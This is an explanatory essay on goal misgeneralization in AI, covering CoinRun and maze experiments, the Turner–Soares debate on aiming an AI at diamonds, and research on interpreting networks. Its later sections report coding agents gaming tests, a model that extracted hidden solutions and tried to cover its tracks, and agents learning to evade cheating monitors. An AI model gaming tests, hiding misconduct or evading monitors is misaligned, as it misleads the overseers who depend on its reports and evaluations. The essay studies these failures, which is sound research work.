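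In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and reached the far end, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

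An agent that ignores the coin will bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the coin lay in plain view behind the trained agent while it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

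A little variation in training was enough to fix this. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and a higher percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then went for coins anywhere in a level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed within larger and larger areas around the corner. To their surprise, the agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large, even though this no longer reliably led them to the cheese.

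The CoinRun agent could have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that it could pass through. It reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The same system also has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the *actor*, which chooses the moves. But the critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the only reward in training was for reaching the coin.

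### Why one reward fits several targets

Like the kitchen robot's three goals, the goals of reaching the coin, reaching the wall and going right all earn the same reward as long as the coin sits against the right-hand wall. They lead to different behaviour only in levels the agent never plays in training.

Shah and colleagues show how badly this can go with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score,

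score = a · cost + b · stops + c · night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and looks for weights a, b and c that explain what the customer chose. The customer, Alice, has the weights −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2. These are the two choices it learned from:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night? | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
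|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: the flight she took | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First choice: rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First choice: rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: the flight she took | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice: rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice: rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

The assistant predicts both choices correctly. But suppose Alice's next options are both non-stop, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice would score them −3 and −12, while the assistant scores them 3 and 11, so it books the night flight.

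The goal an agent learns also depends on which goals its network and training method make easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or come up more often than the intended goal. In one of their games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

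Even the designer's intention may not be clear from the reward. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake if the designer cares about lines, but not if they care about yellow things.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to make the agent consider several goals. Their method compares the training levels with unlabelled levels where the coin has moved, and produces two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right side of the level. A person looks at a picture illustrating each reward and picks one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.4 per cent. The result is hard for others to check because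 the algorithm is a company's proprietary one. The method also used levels of the new kind, which a designer can't always supply because it may not be obvious beforehand what will change.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on aiming

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky makes the much broader claim that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system aim at particular things in its environment, rather than at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". A trained system's goal might refer to something outside the system, as some human goals do, but he counts that as an accident.

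One of his reasons resembles the delusion box problem, in that a capable system could get its reward by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. He also points out that training can correct a false belief, because it leads to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as that goal earns the same reward as the right one. He therefore expects a system's skills to carry over to new situations better than its goals do, as happened with the CoinRun agent. He doesn't say the problem is impossible to solve, and imagines that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain simple methods that work.

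The agents that learned to chase moved coins don't settle whether he is wrong. Everything that looks like a coin in those levels is a coin, so the agents could have been aiming at a patch of pixels. Similarly, the kitchen robot's image goal and cup goal lead to the same behavior until somebody hangs up a photograph. The experiment shows that variation can replace a bad proxy with a better one, but it leaves open the harder question of whether variation can make an agent aim at something beyond its images.

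Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long held that most of the alignment problem is aiming powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than choosing the target. He has since explained that he expects the first advanced systems, by default, to be a tangle of mechanisms with no separate goal, and that what they end up doing will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Some people had taken him to mean that an AI will have a neat slot for its goal, and that the difficulty is getting the right goal into it. He thinks building a system with anything like a stable goal slot would take a much deeper understanding of cognition. He does expect a superintelligent system to settle on a goal eventually, but by then the system wouldn't let anyone change it.

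One reader doubted this last step because people, the only general intelligences we know of, remain unsure of their goals. Another discussed an AI that makes watery stuff, then discovers that some water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. It might decide that only heavy water counts, or divide its resources between the two kinds. This reader took Soares to rule out only an agent that keeps undoing its own work because its parts disagree. If so, knowing that an AI will become consistent doesn't tell us which kind of water it will make.

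### Reasons to think aiming is easier

People come to care about dogs, flowers and friends, even though their brains receive only signals from the senses and the body. This is one of the main observations behind *shard theory*, which alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope helped develop. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, the host describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

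Yudkowsky compares training to evolution instead. Evolution selected our ancestors strictly for passing on their genes, yet people don't make that their goal, and many use contraception. Defenders of shard theory reply that a lifetime of learning is the closer comparison, since evolution never trained any individual's values directly. That seems right, and people show that a learning process can produce goals about outside things, so the CoinRun agent's failure isn't inevitable. But nobody designed human learning to make people love dogs in particular, whereas the robot's designer needs training to produce a chosen target.

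An AI system can understand a goal without having it, as in Wentworth's example of the AI that works for a button press. So although language models are good at working out what people mean, telling one to do nothing that a long list of philosophers and members of the public would object to if fully informed may not give it that goal. Developers train current models to do what they are told, but this training also works through examples and rewards, which may fit more than one target.

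In an early example, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions like "x + y − 3" by first asking the user for any unknown values. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked, "What's 6?" The prompt instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known, but the model followed the pattern in the examples and asked at least one question first.

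Another hope is that a network will already contain a natural concept of the target, so that the designer only has to connect it to the network's behaviour. In one online discussion, a sceptic asked whether this could yield a diamond maximizer. The other participant admitted that the AI might make something bizarre that its concept wrongly counted as diamond, and compared this to images with tiny pixel changes that fool a classifier. But researchers have made some classifiers much harder to fool, and a search for images that such a classifier labels "dog" can produce pictures that look like dogs to people too. An AI with an equally robust concept of diamond might make real diamonds, even if it oddly preferred the usual gem shape. The analogy is optimistic, but it suggests an experiment in which researchers search for whatever a network rates most highly as an example of a concept and see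 whether people agree.

### Turner's plan for diamonds

In 2022 Turner described how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Like Yudkowsky, he chose diamond to avoid the complexity of human values, but he didn't write the goal down as a formula. The plan was only about aiming, so it would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone to make room for its diamonds. It goes roughly like this:

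1. Train a large network to predict images, text and other data that include plenty about diamonds, so that it forms a concept of diamond.
2. Train it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Reward it for approaching diamonds. Swap in other objects and penalise it for approaching those, so that it doesn't learn to like gems or shiny things in general.
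4. Give it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each.
5. Continue until it understands its own training well enough to protect its interest in diamonds from further changes.

Turner calls the result of the third step a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A diamond shard makes the AI more likely to choose a plan when its world-model predicts that the plan leads to diamonds. He expects other shards to form, such as ones for winning games or gaining power. He thinks an AI that only maximizes diamonds would be unnatural and extremely hard to build, so he aims for one that makes a lot of diamonds among other things.

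The third step puts a glass bead where the diamond usually is and penalises the robot for approaching it, which resembles the remedy that worked in CoinRun, moving the coin away from the wall. The designer still has to think of the right objects to swap in. Beads would rule out a liking for anything shiny, but not a liking for synthetic crystals that look exactly like diamond to the robot's camera.

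A critic objected that if people sometimes reward the AI by mistake, it may learn to track how they hand out rewards instead of tracking diamonds. The vault's reporter has the same problem, since it may learn to predict what people believe. Turner replied that an occasional mistake would only slightly strengthen some unrelated habit. He expected an agent early in training to react to the objects in front of it, before it knew enough about the training process to exploit it. His answer therefore depends on the diamond shard forming first, and he lists how to ensure this among the plan's open questions. Another open question is whether the shard would survive if an AI that thought of itself as a robot in a room discovered that it was software running on many distant computers.

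### Soares's reply

In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares argues that this training would produce a stupid robot that steers towards diamonds. Making it intelligent requires tasks that reward thinking, and these would also give it goals about understanding the world or using its memory well. Even its diamond-related goals could be slightly off: it could like glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than there being more of them.

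Turner agreed that other shards would form, but asked why they should replace the diamond shard instead of existing alongside it. He pointed out that his mazes and chess games do require thinking. He accepted that a main way the plan could fail was that the diamond shard might not form properly, and saw this as a question for research.

They disagree most about what happens when the AI examines its own goals. Soares compares the AI to a person who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, yet the person may decide on reflection that the unease was right, so we can't assume that a strong diamond shard would win. Turner answers that an AI deciding mainly by counting diamonds would reject any change to itself that led to fewer of them.

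Turner's argument is sound if the diamond shard is in charge when the AI considers such changes. One commenter thought shards for doing science or gaining power would be better placed to take charge, because they would be more closely tied to the planning the AI uses to reflect. The diamond shard might be more like an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which few people would defend as a moral principle. Another reader suggested rewarding the AI for reaching pro-diamond conclusions when it reflects, but that would train the conclusions it reaches when observed, which could differ from those it would reach unobserved.

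The discussion also returned to evolution when one commenter asked whether people stop having children as they become cleverer and more powerful, since human urges are also a mixture of proxies for reproduction. Most people in rich countries still have children. Another commenter replied that birth rates fall with education and income, and that a population below replacement level eventually dies out. Both points fit the evidence. A mixture of proxies can keep roughly to a target for a long time and then drift away from it as new options, such as contraception, appear.

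Soares and Turner also want different things from the diamond problem. Soares says it was meant to teach us how to aim an idealised mind reliably at a simple target, and a robot that happens to make some diamonds wouldn't teach us that. Turner thinks we can learn to train a useful system without a theory of how to aim minds, just as engineers built good vision systems without knowing how to write their features by hand. One reader suggested training a million agents in slightly different ways and studying which came to value diamonds, but noted that unless researchers could look inside the agents, the ones that seemed best might only be better liars.

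### Moving the cheese inside a network

Researchers can already look inside a small agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent had 3.5 million parameters, and in its training mazes the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

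Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the decision point, they could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the route. So the agent seems to have had more than one goal, with the situation affecting which one it pursued. This resembles Turner's description of shards, though a maze agent is far too simple to show how shards would behave in a mind that reflects.

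Halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids whose strongest values appeared wherever the cheese was. To check that the agent used this information, they replaced the values in those grids with values from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision 40 per cent of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 per cent if it was in the same place.

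They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place of their choosing. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each move along the direct route to a target square and calculated the geometric mean,

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the agent's chance of making each correct move averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. With a 0.647 chance per move, an agent would complete a ten-move route without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time. Targets far from the path to the top right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

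This is direct evidence that a representation inside a trained agent can drive its behaviour, and that people can find and use it. But the edit mostly changes the agent's representation of where the cheese is. This is like sending the kitchen robot to an empty shelf by altering its record of the cup's position. Getting the robot to pursue the cup instead of the camera image would require changing which of its representations guides its actions.

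### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Language models that write software know a lot about what programmers want. Developers often judge the models' code by running automatic tests, which makes passing the tests a proxy for writing correct code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by changing the tests for tasks from existing collections to contradict the written instructions.

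For example, suppose the instructions are to write a function that adds two numbers, but a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent that follows the instructions will fail the test and, ideally, point out the conflict. An ordinary benchmark would count a pass as a success, but here any pass means the agent has violated the instructions, so Zhong and colleagues use the pass rate as a *cheating rate*.

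Some agents edit the test, while others use more elaborate tricks, such as redefining an operator. In the example, an agent could make the function return an object that compares as equal to anything, including the 5 that the test expects. The cheating rate also depends on the prompt's wording, whether the agent has access to the tests, and how it gets feedback on failed attempts.

When an agent passes a test that conflicts with its instructions, that doesn't always show that it understood the task and chose to ignore it. A human programmer might reasonably assume that the tests are up to date and the instructions aren't, and an agent that returns 5 for 2 + 2 could be assuming the same. It's harder to explain an agent that way if it returns an object that compares equal to everything, because that wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants a number, whether the tests or the instructions are correct.

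### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating of this kind can make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced Sol as the company's new flagship model. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

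METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. The figures below, as R&D World reports them, show how much this rule matters:

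| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating runs removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable, so the result isn't a sensible middle figure. The top of the confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

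The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes the model exploiting bugs in the test environment, extracting hidden solutions and then trying to cover its tracks. These actions take skill, so a high cheating rate doesn't mean the model is weak. It also doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the tasks without cheating. The swing in the estimates shows only that METR couldn't tell how many tasks the model would have completed if it had tried to do them honestly.

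### Mistaking the target and gaming the score

The CoinRun agent and a coding agent that rewrites its tests both fail to do what people wanted, but the coding agent still scores well because it exploits a flawed reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was trained with. The CoinRun agent lost reward by running past the coin, so it can't have been pursuing reward effectively.

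Shah and colleagues describe an even clearer case, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers gave it a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points. Its inputs included its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than to seek points.

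Before attributing any goal to a system, researchers also need to rule out that it has simply broken down. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. One averages over possible goals and the other over fixed rules for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent:

P(path if goal-directed) = Σ P(path given goal) · P(goal)

P(path if mechanical) = Σ P(path given rule) · P(rule)

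One test in a small grid world used generated paths that went straight to where the goal used to be. With the two explanations assumed equally likely beforehand, the calculation gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Paths that mostly wandered at random got 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it doesn't show whether the agent also understood the intended goal.

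Shah and colleagues suggest testing for ability separately, by checking whether a little further training or a better prompt gets the system to do the intended task. For a coding agent, researchers could ask it to explain the task, then see whether it cheats less when told that passing by breaking the instructions won't count. If it explains the task correctly and stops cheating, it probably understood all along. Attempts to hide the cheating are stronger evidence, because an agent that believed it was doing what people wanted would have little reason to hide anything.

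An agent that games tests may not be aiming at the score. A model that earned reward in training for passing tests could have acquired a habit of making tests pass, much as the CoinRun agent acquired a habit of going right. Such a model would cheat on a test even if nobody attached a reward to the result. Researchers could find out which target a model has by offering it a choice between passing a visible test and getting a higher score some other way.

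The remedies differ too. More varied levels taught the CoinRun agent to go for the coin because they supplied information its training had lacked. A coding agent that already understands the task has the information it needs, and more training with the same tests would reward it for cheating again. Developers could keep the tests out of its reach or have a second system look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues offer their impossible tasks as a way to check such monitors. But if developers then train the agent to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn either to cheat less or to hide its cheating better. Yudkowsky gives the same warning about any detector of bad intentions that developers train a system against.
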